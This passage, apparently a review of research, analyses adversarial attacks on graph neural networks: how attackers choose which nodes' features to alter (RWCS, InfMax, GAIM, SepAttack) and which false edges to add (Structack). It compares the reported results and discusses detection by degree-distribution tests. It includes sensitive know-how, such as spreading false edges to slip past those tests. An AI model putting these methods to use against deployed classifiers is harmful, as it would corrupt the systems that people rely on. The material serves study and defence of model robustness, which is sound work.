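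On a small synthetic graph with four communities, InfMax and GC-RWCS spread their chosen nodes more evenly across the communities than the other methods. This fits the view that avoiding overlap matters more than the exact formula.

### How well the assumptions hold

Both derivations assume that each ReLU is active or inactive at random, independently of the data and of every other ReLU. This cannot be literally true, because a ReLU's state in a trained network is determined by its input. Theorists have used similar assumptions for ordinary neural networks. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020) offers a more defensible interpretation, in which the activation function is random and the results describe the average over many networks, but an attacker targets one particular network.

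Independence is doubtful even in networks with random weights. *On the effect of the activation function* (2019) proves that the inputs to the second layer of such a network are not independent. The proof compares the squared sizes of the inputs, so it does not directly rule out independent on and off states. The doubt is stronger for a GCN, because it applies the same weights at every node. In a citation graph, two linked papers with similar words and neighbours give a unit almost the same input, so the unit is usually on for both or off for both.

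The ranking is less fragile than this suggests. Leaving out ReLU gives the same matrix Mᴸ, and the resulting linearised GCN is about as accurate as the original on citation graphs. The nearly linear rise in loss on Citeseer also supports the approximation. The case is weaker for a GAT, because its learned weights can differ from 1/dᵤ and the only evidence is that the attack worked.

To check the thresholds, Ma, Deng and Mei trained a GCN on Cora 1,000 times from different starting weights and plotted the distribution of the threshold for each of 18 randomly selected nodes. Many of the plots were bell-shaped, and for most nodes the frequency fell as the threshold rose above zero, as submodularity requires. Because ρ is unknown, they set it to 1, which rescales the thresholds but doesn't change the shape of the plots.

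That supports the general shape but not the specific distributions. A normal distribution with mean zero puts half of all thresholds below zero, which would mean the model misclassifies half the nodes before any attack. The GCN on Cora misclassified about 15%. This mismatch doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on the shape above zero. A more serious problem is that both rules give every node the same distribution, so they treat a confidently classified paper as no harder to flip than a borderline one. The attacker could correct this only by seeing some predictions, and Ma, Deng and Mei suggest using a small number of queries to do so.

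The width of the distribution also has to match the strength of the feature change. A smaller λ means higher thresholds, so the cap should be higher too. When Ma, Deng and Mei reduced λ to very small values but left the cap a at 0.01, RWCS sometimes did better than InfMax-Unif against a GCN. Overlapping influence helps when thresholds are high, and the fixed cap discards it.

### What later attacks changed

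Later researchers questioned whether choosing nodes should be separate from changing their features. In *GAIM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) give each node its own feature change and rank nodes by what that change can achieve. Their attacker trains a linearised GCN as a surrogate. For each candidate v and each node u near it, the attacker looks for the change to v's features that pushes u most strongly towards some other class. Because each feature contributes separately in a linear model, the attacker can do this simply by setting the most useful features, up to 2% of all features, to their highest or lowest allowed value.

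The score of v is the number of nearby nodes that such changes can flip to the same wrong class. Yang and colleagues require a single class because changes that push neighbours towards different classes can cancel out when the attacker merges them into one change. GAIM keeps the correction for overlap, so a neighbour that has counted towards one candidate's score cannot count towards another's. It also keeps the limits on budget and degree.

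In tests by Yang and colleagues, GAIM lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.3% to 67.6%, while degree, the best of the other methods, lowered it to 80.0%. Most of that advantage comes from GAIM's tailored feature changes. When GAIM had to use one shared change for all nodes, accuracy was 77.7%, about two points lower than with degree. The main comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method ranks nodes best, since all the other methods used a shared change.

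Their results for the older methods also conflict with those of Ma, Deng and Mei. Both teams attacked a GAT on PubMed, altered 1% of the nodes and excluded the 10% with the highest degree. The table shows percent accuracy after the attack.

| Nodes chosen by | Ma, Deng and Mei | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| Random | 72.8 | 66.1 |
| Degree | 62.2 | 53.7 |
| PageRank | 73.3 | 58.7 |
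| RWCS | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| GC-RWCS | 55.4 | 78.9 |
| InfMax-Unif | 53.7 | 78.5 |
| InfMax-Norm | 52.5 | 78.1 |
| GAIM | not tested | 47.8 |

In the newer test, GC-RWCS and both InfMax rules did far less damage than random choice. A weaker feature change probably doesn't explain this, because random choice did more damage than in the earlier test. Yang and colleagues say they used the original settings and do not discuss the reversal. One of the older methods, InfMax-Unif, still did well on Cora with a GAT, where it lowered accuracy to 52.7%, well below GAIM's 61.2%. Degree is the only simple rule in the table that beats random choice by a wide margin in both columns without tuning, although PageRank also did well in the newer test.

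Yang and colleagues left the random-walk methods out of their tests on two larger graphs because Mᴸ is too demanding to compute. This is an obstacle for GC-RWCS and InfMax, which need the individual entries of Mᴸ, but RWCS needs only the column sums, which an attacker can get by passing one number per node along the edges L times. On Reddit, a graph of 232,965 nodes, GAIM lowered a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1% by altering 0.1% of the nodes, while choosing nodes by PageRank lowered it only to 92.4%. Reddit's node features have no natural range, so the attacker could make very large changes.

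Researchers have since revisited each part of the original set-up. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives how to spread a feature budget over all nodes according to degree. In targeted attacks, only the influence on one node matters, so *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) selects nodes by how much each one influences the target's classification instead of by column sum.

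*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of unrealistic features by changing the text itself, in graphs where a language model turns each node's text into features. The attacker masks words one at a time and in combination to find those that matter most to the predictions for a node and its neighbours, then replaces them with plausible alternatives. To reward misclassification directly, the attacker adds a bonus to a replacement's score if it flips a prediction. The attacker must see the model's outputs, which Ma and colleagues do not allow.

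Benchmark results from 2026 support one part of the random-walk account. Ngo and colleagues tested feature versions of five attacks that rely on a model, including Nettack, and found an average success rate of 94.85% on low-degree targets and 11.92% on high-degree ones. This is consistent with the matrix M, in which each neighbour has less weight when a node has more links. The same dilution is one argument for attaching false edges to nodes with few links. The test did not include RWCS, GC-RWCS or InfMax, so it does not settle the conflict over PubMed.

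Other recent attackers add new nodes instead of altering existing ones. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that attackers do this because changing existing nodes or edges requires permissions they may not have. They must then choose where to attach a new node. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) derives an approximate upper limit on how far an injected node can shift the prediction for a nearby node. The limit rises with the injected node's number of links and falls with the target node's degree, much as one would expect from the random-walk weights.

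*PEANUT* (2026) places injected nodes to change the representations of all nodes as much as possible, without using gradients. As with RWCS, the difficulty is that the attacker controls the total size of the change but not where it goes, and even a large change doesn't alter a node's predicted class if the order of its class scores stays the same.

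## Spreading feature changes according to degree

RWCS and the methods that followed it select a few nodes and change their features strongly. An attacker could instead change every node's features slightly, but would then have to decide how to divide the total change among them. Mafi and colleagues derived that, for a linearised GCN, the size of each node's change should be proportional to the square root of its degree. They call the attack SepAttack because its formula separates into one factor that depends only on the graph and another that depends only on the model's weights.

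### The largest change in the outputs

Let ΔX be the matrix of feature changes, with one row per node. In a linearised GCN with L layers, it changes the class scores by

Âᴸ ΔX W,

where W is the product of the learned weight matrices. The attacker wants the largest possible change in the scores, but the squared entries of ΔX may add up to no more than a budget γ. With yes-or-no features, each word added or removed contributes 1 to that sum, so γ is also the number of changed words.

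Mafi and colleagues measure the change in scores by its spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length one. Summing the squared changes in all class scores gives the same answer and is easier to follow.

1. Split the feature changes into eigenvectors of Â. An eigenvector is a list of one number per node that Â merely multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Because Â is symmetric, any ΔX can be written as Σ vᵢεᵢᵀ, where the vᵢ are eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other, and εᵢ holds one coefficient per feature.
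2. Work out what each part costs and achieves. The part along vᵢ uses ‖εᵢ‖² of the budget. If its eigenvalue is ηᵢ, it adds ηᵢ²ᴸ‖Wᵀεᵢ‖² to the squared change in scores.
3. Put the whole budget on the leading eigenvector v₁. Its eigenvalue is 1, and on a connected graph all the others are smaller in absolute value, so averaging over neighbours shrinks every part except the one along v₁.
4. Choose the features. The best ε₁ points along w₁, the top singular vector of W, which is the combination of features that moves the class scores most.

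The result is

ΔX* = √γ v₁ w₁ᵀ,

and the squared change in scores is γσ², where σ is the largest singular value of W.

The entries of v₁ are proportional to √dᵤ, where dᵤ again counts the self-loop. If every node v starts with the value √dᵥ, the GCN's averaging rule gives node u the value Σ √dᵥ/√(dᵤdᵥ). This sum has dᵤ terms of 1/√dᵤ each, so it equals √dᵤ. The averaging leaves every value unchanged, so the eigenvalue is 1.

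### How much each node gets

In a star with one hub and four leaves, the hub has dᵤ = 5 and each leaf has dᵤ = 2, for a total of 13. The hub gets 5/13 of the squared budget and each leaf gets 2/13. If γ = 1, the change to the hub's features has length √(5/13), or about 0.62, and the change to each leaf's features has length √(2/13), or about 0.39. Mafi and colleagues describe the allocation as proportional to degree. This is true of the squared budget, but the length of the change grows with the square root of degree, so a node with four times the degree gets a change twice as long.

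A node's share of SepAttack's squared budget also equals the share of time that a random walker who can stay put and never jumps spends there in the long run. As the number of steps grows, RWCS scores approach the same proportions. In the star, they approach 1.92 for the hub and 0.77 for each leaf, close to their values of 1.84 and 0.79 after two steps. Unlike RWCS scores with few steps, SepAttack's allocation depends only on the node's own degree. It is also the same for any number of layers.

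An attacker who can only add or remove whole words has to round this solution. Mafi and colleagues score each pair of node and word by √dᵤ times the word's entry in w₁, then make the highest-scoring possible changes. Rounding favours hubs much more than the original formula does. √dᵤ is 10 for a hub with dᵤ = 100 and 2 for a typical paper with dᵤ = 4, so the attacker will change any word at the hub with more than a fifth of the top word's weight before changing any word at the typical paper.

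### What the attacker has to know

An attacker can compute the graph factor from the nodes' degrees alone, but needs the weights of the victim model or a surrogate to compute the feature direction w₁. Mafi and colleagues classify their attack as white-box.

One experiment tested how much each factor matters by replacing it with a random vector. The attacked model was a two-layer GCN that kept its ReLU. The total change, spread over the whole graph, had length δ = √γ = 10, equivalent to changing 100 words. Cora and Citeseer have binary features, but the experiment used the unrounded solution, so the attacked papers contained fractions of words. The table gives the percent accuracy without an attack and the percentage points lost under each version of the attack, averaged over five runs.

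| Graph | Features | Accuracy without attack | Loss, SepAttack | Loss, random graph factor | Loss, random feature direction | Loss, both factors random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | yes-or-no | 82.6 | 17.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Citeseer | yes-or-no | 74.6 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cora-ML | continuous | 85.5 | 57.4 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PubMed | continuous | 86.1 | 43.7 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

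An attacker who knows the nodes' degrees but not which features matter gains almost nothing from the square-root rule, because changing features in a random direction has almost no effect. In a linearised GCN, the class scores depend on at most as many feature directions as there are classes, which on Cora means 7 out of 1,433. A random direction therefore puts only about 0.5% of the squared budget into directions that can affect the scores.

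A random graph factor reduces the damage on the continuous-feature graphs from 57.4 to 11.2 points on Cora-ML and from 43.7 to 11.1 on PubMed. This drop overstates the importance of degree, because about half the entries of a random vector are negative, so neighbouring nodes often receive opposite changes that cancel out when the GCN averages them. In the star with a one-layer GCN, equal changes at all five nodes achieve 96% of the largest possible squared change in scores. Reversing the sign at the four leaves cuts this to 25%.

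A fairer comparison keeps w₁ but gives every node the same change. At δ = 10, this did only 3 to 10 points less damage than the square-root rule. So most of the graph factor's benefit comes from pushing all nodes in the same direction, which an attacker can do without seeing the graph. On PubMed at the largest budget, adding the same amount to every feature of every node did slightly more damage than SepAttack.

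### Targeted attacks with a few changed words

Mafi and colleagues also compared SepAttack with two targeted attacks: Nettack, which chooses changes greedily by their effect on a surrogate model, and IG-Attack, which scores each change by averaging gradients over several steps. They attacked 40 correctly classified papers in each of Cora and Citeseer, changing one to five words per target. They ran the attacks in a direct mode and in an influence mode limited to the target's neighbours. SepAttack had the highest success rate in all 20 combinations of graph, mode and number of words changed, although they ran IG-Attack only in the direct mode.

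With five changed words in the direct mode, SepAttack succeeded on 23.0% of the Cora targets, Nettack on 19.5% and IG-Attack on 13.0%. On Citeseer, the rates were 19.5%, 10.5% and 6.0%. SepAttack took 5 milliseconds per target on Cora and Nettack took 352, so SepAttack was about 70 times faster. On Citeseer, it was about 35 times faster.

These results do not test the square-root rule, because the targeted version of SepAttack uses a different formula. It weights each node by its entry in the target's column of Âᴸ, which measures the node's influence on the target. It also replaces w₁ with the feature direction that most raises the score of the second-placed class relative to the true one. In the direct mode the attacker alters only one node, so there are no changes to divide among nodes and the comparison covers only which words to change.

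It is not obvious why SepAttack wins that comparison. In the linear model, each changed word adds a separate amount to the gap between the two classes, so both attacks would choose the same words if they used the same weights and could change any word. Nettack's limits on added words or its use of a surrogate could explain SepAttack's lead, which on Cora is between one and two of the 40 targets.

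Nettack's success rate in this test is also surprisingly low. Ngo and colleagues found that a feature version of Nettack with five changes caused 63.3% of its targets on Cora to be misclassified, more than three times the rate here. They chose their 50 targets differently, which may explain part of the gap.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker without the victim's weights can compute w₁ from a different model trained on the same data. To test this, Mafi and colleagues designed the feature changes on a GCN and applied them to four other architectures: GAT, JKNet, GraphSAGE (which treats a node's own vector separately from its neighbours') and APPNP (which makes a prediction for each node and then spreads it through the graph). They also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the features along the gradient and scales the change back to the budget.

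The first two columns of figures show the original GCN's accuracy loss in percentage points at δ = 10. The transfer rate is another model's accuracy loss as a percentage of the GCN's.

| Graph | SepAttack, loss on GCN | PGD, loss on GCN | SepAttack, transfer rate | PGD, transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.2 | 23.0 | 27–73% | 75–92% |
| Citeseer | 12.5 | 24.1 | 20–43% | 64–88% |
| Cora-ML | 57.4 | 76.2 | 97–102% | within 6 points of 100% |
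| PubMed | 43.7 | 64.1 | 99–104% | within 6 points of 100% |

On the continuous-feature graphs, SepAttack worked about as well on the other models as on the GCN. Mafi and colleagues attribute this to the models learning similar feature directions, since degrees are the same for every model. PGD transferred equally well on these graphs, so good transfer does not require the separation into two factors.

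On Cora and Citeseer, the learned directions differed more, and SepAttack lost much of its effect, lowering GraphSAGE's accuracy on Cora by less than five points. An attacker who relies on a surrogate for word features should therefore expect much less damage than in the white-box tests.

### Large output changes and few errors

With the same budget, PGD did more damage than SepAttack on all four graphs. This is consistent with the theorem, because SepAttack maximises the change in class scores, not the number of errors. A large change in the scores can leave many predictions the same, as can a large change in the loss in the random-walk attacks.

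SepAttack moves every node's class scores in the same direction. In the linear model, even an unlimited budget could only make the GCN predict the same class for every node, so nodes that belong to that class would still be classified correctly. Reversing the direction changes the scores by the same amount but can cause a different number of errors, so Mafi and colleagues try both directions and keep the more damaging one.

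The square-root rule also shifts the scores of hubs most, although hubs are often hard to flip. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024) proves that, whatever the training method, a GNN is generally less likely to misclassify a test node with many links. When Ngo and colleagues attacked individual nodes on Cora, the average misclassification rate fell from 88% for nodes with one link to 6% for nodes with 14. Hubs have less protection against SepAttack, because all their neighbours change in the same direction. But a hub's clean class scores also tend to be larger, because the GCN adds up more neighbours and divides their weights by only the square root of the hub's degree. So its margin can grow along with the shift.

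The difference between output change and errors is greatest on a disconnected graph, such as the full Cora, where each component has its own eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Putting the whole budget on two papers that cite only each other changes the scores by as much in total as spreading it over thousands of papers, but can cause at most two errors.

The theorem also does not help to identify vulnerable graphs, because the maximum γσ² does not depend on the graph. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, had derived an upper limit on a GCN's vulnerability to feature changes that depends on the graph. The limit is the product of the norms of each layer's weights and a sum over walks, and they conclude that sparser graphs tend to be more robust. The two results can both be correct because they use different measures of output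 change.

Mafi and colleagues suggest that their theorem also explains a bias towards high-degree nodes in gradient attacks, and cite *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). But that paper shows a different bias, in which the usual loss favours nodes to which the model gives a low probability of the correct class, whatever their degree.

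### Real networks and limited access

The proof applies to a GCN without ReLU and to features that can take any value. Its maximum is not necessarily an upper limit for the real network with binary features, although Mafi and colleagues argue that it is. Allowing fractional feature values can only raise the maximum, but removing ReLU can lower it. Suppose a network has one feature x and two hidden units, which receive x and −x, and adds the two units to get its output. Without ReLU, the output is always zero, so no attack can change it. With ReLU, the output is |x|, which an attacker can change by changing x. Multiplying the largest singular values of the separate layers would give a valid limit, much as Abbahaddou and colleagues multiply the layers' norms.

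The theorem also assumes that the attacker can alter every node. When the attacker can alter only some, Mafi and colleagues apply the square-root rule to those nodes and scale the changes up to use the whole budget. They offer this as a heuristic, without a proof that it is optimal. In tests where the attacker could alter 100 randomly chosen nodes, it did more damage than equal or random allocation.

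When an attacker can access only some nodes, the square-root rule can be far from optimal even in the linear model. If two accessible nodes are too far apart to influence any of the same nodes, putting the whole budget on one of them produces the largest squared change in scores, but the rule would split the budget between them. The exact solution for limited access is the leading eigenvector of the part of Â²ᴸ that covers the accessible nodes, which an attacker could compute from the graph.

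SepAttack did better than PGD on three heterophilous graphs of university web pages. On the Wisconsin graph, it raised the misclassification rate from 47.1% to 73.7%, while PGD reached 65.9% and varied much more between runs. However, Mafi and colleagues report leading eigenvalues of 2.23 to 2.30 for these graphs. On an undirected graph with GCN weights, the leading eigenvalue is always 1, so the theorem does not cover the matrices they describe.

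Defenders can also use the formula. Mafi and colleagues trained GCNs to keep their outputs stable when the features move along SepAttack's direction or its opposite. At δ = 10, this raised accuracy under SepAttack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. These models had only 20 labelled papers per class, and the undefended GCN's 16.0% on Cora was far below the 65.4% it reached in the earlier test with the same budget. The defence has not been tested against an adaptive attacker who moves the features in other directions.

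## Linking low-centrality nodes that are far apart

RWCS and SepAttack select the nodes whose features an attacker changes. An attacker who can only add edges has to choose which pairs of nodes to link. Structack, an untargeted poisoning attack by Hussain and colleagues, makes this choice using only the adjacency matrix. It links low-centrality nodes that are far apart.

### Why low degree helps

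In a GCN, a neighbour v has weight 1/√(dᵤdᵥ) in the average for node u, where both degrees include the self-loop. If a paper in a citation graph has three links and gains a false one, dᵤ rises from 4 to 5. If the new neighbour had one link before, dᵥ is now 3 and its weight is 1/√15, or about 0.26. If it had 100 links, dᵥ is now 102 and its weight is 1/√510, or about 0.044. The paper's own features have weight 1/5, which is less than the low-degree neighbour's weight but more than four times the hub's.

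Hussain and colleagues extend this to several layers by leaving out ReLU and following every route from u to v. The influence of v's features on u is then

Jᵤᵥ = (1/√(dᵤdᵥ)) Σ Π 1/dₖ,

where the sum runs over all walks from u to v with one step per layer, and the product over the nodes k in between. If a two-layer GCN connects u and v only by the false edge, there are two such walks: one stays at u for a step and then crosses, and the other crosses and then stays at v. The sum is therefore 1/dᵤ + 1/dᵥ. In the example, the influence is 0.138 for the obscure neighbour and 0.009 for the hub, so the ratio between them grows from about 6 to about 15.

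This formula covers only the new neighbour's own features. A two-layer GCN also brings in the features of that neighbour's other neighbours, and a hub has many. If all the other papers have four links each, the Cora average, the hub's 100 other neighbours have a combined weight of 0.196 in the target's output, while the obscure paper's one other neighbour has a weight of 0.067. When the new neighbour's own weight is included, either link brings in features with a total weight of about 0.20.

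The two edges differ mainly in how much they affect the paper at the other end. The target and its three old neighbours have a combined weight of 0.29 in the obscure paper's output and 0.04 in the hub's. A false edge between two low-degree papers can therefore flip both predictions, while an edge to a hub has a realistic chance of flipping only one.

The calculation depends on how the model weights neighbours. In the GCN variant that takes a true average, the new neighbour has a weight of 1/5 whatever its own degree, so a low-degree neighbour loses the advantage it has in Hussain and colleagues' single-layer formula. Low-degree nodes would still be easier to disturb, because their averages contain few vectors. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings might call for other strategies.

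Hussain and colleagues tested the idea on a GCN with its ReLU in place. They sorted the nodes of five graphs into ten equal groups by degree. For each pair of groups, they added 5% more edges between randomly chosen members and trained the model on the resulting graph. Links between low-degree nodes lowered accuracy the most, and accuracy was higher when the linked nodes had higher degrees.

### Why distance can stand in for class

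A false edge does the most harm when it joins nodes of different classes, but this attacker has no labels. Hussain and colleagues use distance in the graph instead, reasoning that distant nodes tend to lie in different communities, groups with many links inside and few to the rest of the graph.

Suppose a graph has two communities of equal size, and each node that a search reaches leads to four new nodes in its own community and one in the other. The search finds 4 nodes from the starting node's community and 1 from the other at one step, 17 and 8 at two steps, and 76 and 49 at three steps. The share from the starting node's community therefore falls from 80% to 61%. The early steps also reach more of that community, so the most distant nodes come mostly from the other one.

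Hussain and colleagues support this point with a theorem from Bhattacharyya and Bickel's *Community Detection in Networks using Graph Distance* (2014), which applies to random graphs with built-in communities. Two nodes in the same community are typically log n / log a steps apart, where n is the number of nodes and a is the average number of links a node has inside its community. Nodes in different communities are typically log n / log λ steps apart, where λ describes how fast a search spreads through the whole graph. Distances within a community are shorter only if λ is smaller than a, which Bhattacharyya and Bickel assume. The assumption is doubtful, because links to other communities can only speed up a search. In the calculation above, the search grows by a factor of 5 per step over the whole graph and by a factor of 4 inside one community. The theorem is therefore weaker support for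 the attack than the simple count.

Communities must also match classes. In *On the Impact of Communities on Semi-supervised Classification Using Graph Neural Networks*, Hussain, Duricic and colleagues (2020) measured how much knowing a node's community reduces uncertainty about its class. The reduction was 69% on Cora-ML, 65% on Citeseer and 67% on PubMed, but only 32% on WebKB, a graph of university web pages. When they rewired the citation graphs to remove the communities but keep each paper's number of links, GNN accuracy fell much further than when they kept the communities and evened out the degrees. On WebKB, a classifier that ignored the links beat every GNN they tried. Linking distant nodes is therefore likely to achieve little on a graph like WebKB.

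On the five graphs in the Structack experiments, false edges lowered accuracy more when they linked nodes that were farther apart. To test this, Hussain and colleagues picked a random node for each false edge, sorted all other nodes into ten groups by their distance from it, and linked it to a random member of one group.

### The algorithm

With a budget of k edges, the attacker proceeds as follows.

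1. Compute the centrality of every node and take the 2k least central ones.
2. Put the k least central of these in one set and the remaining k in another.
3. Compute the similarity of every node in the first set to every node in the second.
4. Pair the nodes one to one so that the total similarity of the pairs is as low as possible.
5. Add an edge between the two nodes of each pair.

The Hungarian algorithm solves step 4 exactly, while taking the least similar pair first sometimes misses the best pairing. Suppose nodes a and b have to be paired with c and d, and the similarities are 0 for a and c, 1 for a and d, 1 for b and c, and 5 for b and d. Starting with a and c leaves b with d, for a total similarity of 5. The best pairing, a with d and b with c, has a total of 2.

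On Cora, a 5% budget adds 253 edges, which give one new link each to 506 papers, a fifth of the graph. On Polblogs, a 5% budget adds 835 edges. These have 1,670 endpoints, more than the number of blogs, so some blogs must have received more than one false edge. The published algorithm does not cover this case.

Hussain and colleagues tried five centralities in step 1: degree, PageRank, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality. Eigenvector centrality scores each node in proportion to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a node far from the densest part of the graph can score low even if it has a fair number of links.

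For step 3 they tried three similarities:

- Katz similarity counts all walks between two nodes and gives longer ones less weight. It is the sum of (αA)ⁱ over all lengths i. With α = 0.1, a direct link counts 0.1 and each two-step walk 0.01.
- Community similarity first splits the graph into communities with the Louvain method, a fast algorithm that looks for densely linked groups. The similarity of two nodes is then the density of edges between their communities.
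- Distance similarity uses the length of the shortest path, and a longer path means a lower similarity.

The Katz sum is finite only if α is less than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of A, so on Cora α must be below 0.25. Hussain and colleagues describe 0.85 as a typical choice, but that would work only after rescaling the matrix.

### DICE, a baseline that uses labels

Hussain and colleagues compared Structack with several attacks that use more information. The simplest is DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally". Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) devised it in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* for a group that wants to escape community-detection software. Members cut some of the links among themselves and befriend outsiders, so the software no longer finds a dense cluster. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes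 a version in which a parameter p sets the share of the budget used for deletions. The group needs to know only its own links and some outsiders.

To attack a classifier, the attacker uses classes in place of the group, deleting random edges between nodes of the same class and adding random edges between nodes of different classes. In the version of DICE used in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), the attacker decides at random whether each change adds or deletes an edge. This attacker knows the true labels of all nodes, including the test nodes, which no realistic attacker would know.

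### The damage at a 5% budget

The table gives the percent accuracy of a GCN that Hussain and colleagues trained on each perturbed graph. Metattack and PGD choose edges by gradients, Metattack using a surrogate model and PGD using the victim's parameters. The Structack row gives the range for the seven best combinations of centrality and similarity.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | PubMed |
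|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random edges | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| Structack | 71.3–71.9 | 78.4–79.0 | 80.1–80.5 | 75.3–78.9 | 84.1–84.8 |
| DICE | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | did not finish |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

On Cora, the best Structack variant lowers the model's accuracy by 5 points, or roughly one extra error for every two false edges. Adding random edges causes more than half of that loss. Metattack and PGD do clearly more damage on Cora, but Structack matches both on Cora-ML without using node features or labels.

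On Polblogs, where the attack looks strongest, all seven variants beat PGD and five beat Metattack. Beating PGD shows little there, because PGD did no better than random edges. The lead over Metattack was at most 1.7 points, and results varied by more than a point between runs. On Citeseer, the attack barely changed accuracy, which stayed within 0.6 points of the unattacked model's. Over the five graphs together, however, Hussain and colleagues found each of the seven variants significantly more damaging than random edges.

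DICE does less damage than Structack on three of the five graphs, even though it uses the node labels. On Cora, labels help little in choosing which edges to add, because there are seven classes and most random pairs of nodes differ in class anyway. DICE also selects nodes without regard to degree and spends part of its budget on deletions. It was weaker still in the tests by Zügner and Günnemann, where it raised the misclassification rate on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 18.0%, perhaps because they allowed only small changes to the degree distribution.

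### Centrality against similarity

Hussain and colleagues tested all 24 combinations of six ways to choose nodes (the five centralities and random choice) and four ways to link them (the three similarities and random linking). The table shows percent accuracy on Cora, where results typically varied by about half a percentage point between runs.

| Nodes chosen by | Community | Distance | Katz | Random linking |
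|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 78.5 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 79.6 |
| PageRank | 78.9 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| Betweenness | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Closeness | 80.0 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Eigenvector | 80.2 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| Random choice | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 80.6 |

Centrality mattered more than similarity. Choosing nodes by PageRank and linking them at random lowered accuracy by 1.6 points more than fully random edges did, while choosing nodes at random and matching them by similarity lowered it by at most 0.3 points more. The differences between degree and PageRank were within the noise, as expected, because the two scores are very close on undirected graphs. Closeness and eigenvector centrality hardly beat random choice, probably because both measure a node's position in the whole graph and so select many nodes with several links.

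On Polblogs, the order was reversed. Choosing blogs by degree and linking them at random gave 82.5% accuracy, slightly below the 83.6% for random edges. Matching randomly chosen blogs by community gave 79.9%, and doing both gave 75.7%. The order probably reversed because Polblogs has only two classes. About half of all random edges join blogs of the same class and are wasted, so an attacker gains a lot by linking across communities. With seven classes of equal size, only one random edge in seven would be wasted. The choice of blogs could also make less difference on Polblogs because the budget was large enough to give every blog a false edge.

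Low degree and distance only partly explain why an edge is harmful. Zügner and Günnemann found that the edges Metattack added to Cora-ML had only a slight tendency to connect low-degree nodes and nodes that were far apart. Their limit on changes to the degree distribution may have kept Metattack from using more low-degree nodes, but Metattack still did much more damage than DICE under the same limit.

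### Running time

Structack is fast because it trains no model. Using degree and community similarity, it took about 3 seconds on Cora, compared with 8 minutes for Metattack and 12 for PGD. On PubMed, Structack took less than two minutes, while PGD took 26 hours, partly because PGD did not fit in GPU memory and had to run on CPUs. Hussain and colleagues stopped Metattack there after three weeks.

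The choice of similarity measure largely determines how much time and memory the attack needs, since Katz similarity requires a value for every pair of nodes. On PubMed, Katz raised the running time to about 98 minutes with degree centrality and the memory from 0.9 to 13.9 gigabytes, but increased the damage by less than half a point. An attacker with a large graph would do better to measure similarity by communities. Even then, the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the budget, so ten times as many edges take up to a thousand times as long to match. To add 5% more edges to a graph with hundreds of millions of them, an attacker would need a faster way to pair the nodes.

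### How easily a defender notices

Adding an edge to hundreds of papers with few links changes the degree distribution. Hussain and colleagues therefore compared the original and perturbed graphs with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They applied it to degrees and to local clustering coefficients (the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are linked), and counted an attack as unnoticeable if the test showed no significant change in either.

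On Cora, the variants based on degree and PageRank went undetected only up to a budget of 0.75% of the edges, or 38 edges. Hussain and colleagues measured the damage at a budget of 253 edges. If damage grew in proportion to the budget, changing 38 edges would lower accuracy by less than one point. The detection limit was lower on Cora-ML (0.5%), PubMed (0.3%) and Polblogs (0.2%). PGD was more damaging and harder to detect, going unnoticed up to 7.5% on Cora, but it needs the victim's parameters.

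These limits follow almost directly from the algorithm. The papers with the lowest degree have one link each, and each false edge gives two of them a second link. With 2,485 papers in each graph, the test result becomes significant once the cumulative distributions differ by about 3.9 percentage points, or 96 papers. A budget of 0.75% gives 76 papers a second link, and a budget of 1%, the next one Hussain and colleagues tried, does so for 100. The same calculation gives the reported limits on the other four graphs.

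A less greedy attacker could probably avoid the degree test by spreading the 506 edge ends over papers with one to six links, about 84 at each degree, because the test depends on how many papers cross any one degree. This would do less damage because the false neighbours would have less weight, and the clustering test might still detect the attack. Hussain and colleagues also expect that more careful selection would make the attack harder to notice but less damaging.

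The test also favours the defender because it requires a clean copy of the graph. In a social network that gains and loses links every day, the degree distribution shifts even without an attack. Hussain and colleagues suggest comparing the graph with a model of its normal growth, or using data that record when each edge appeared.

### Why feature attacks prefer hubs

Attacks on low-degree nodes and attacks on well-connected nodes both follow from the same weights, 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), but their budgets limit different things. The advice to choose low-degree nodes therefore only appears to contradict the random-walk attacks of Ma and colleagues, which alter the best-connected nodes they are allowed to touch, and the result of Mafi and colleagues that the largest feature changes belong at hubs.

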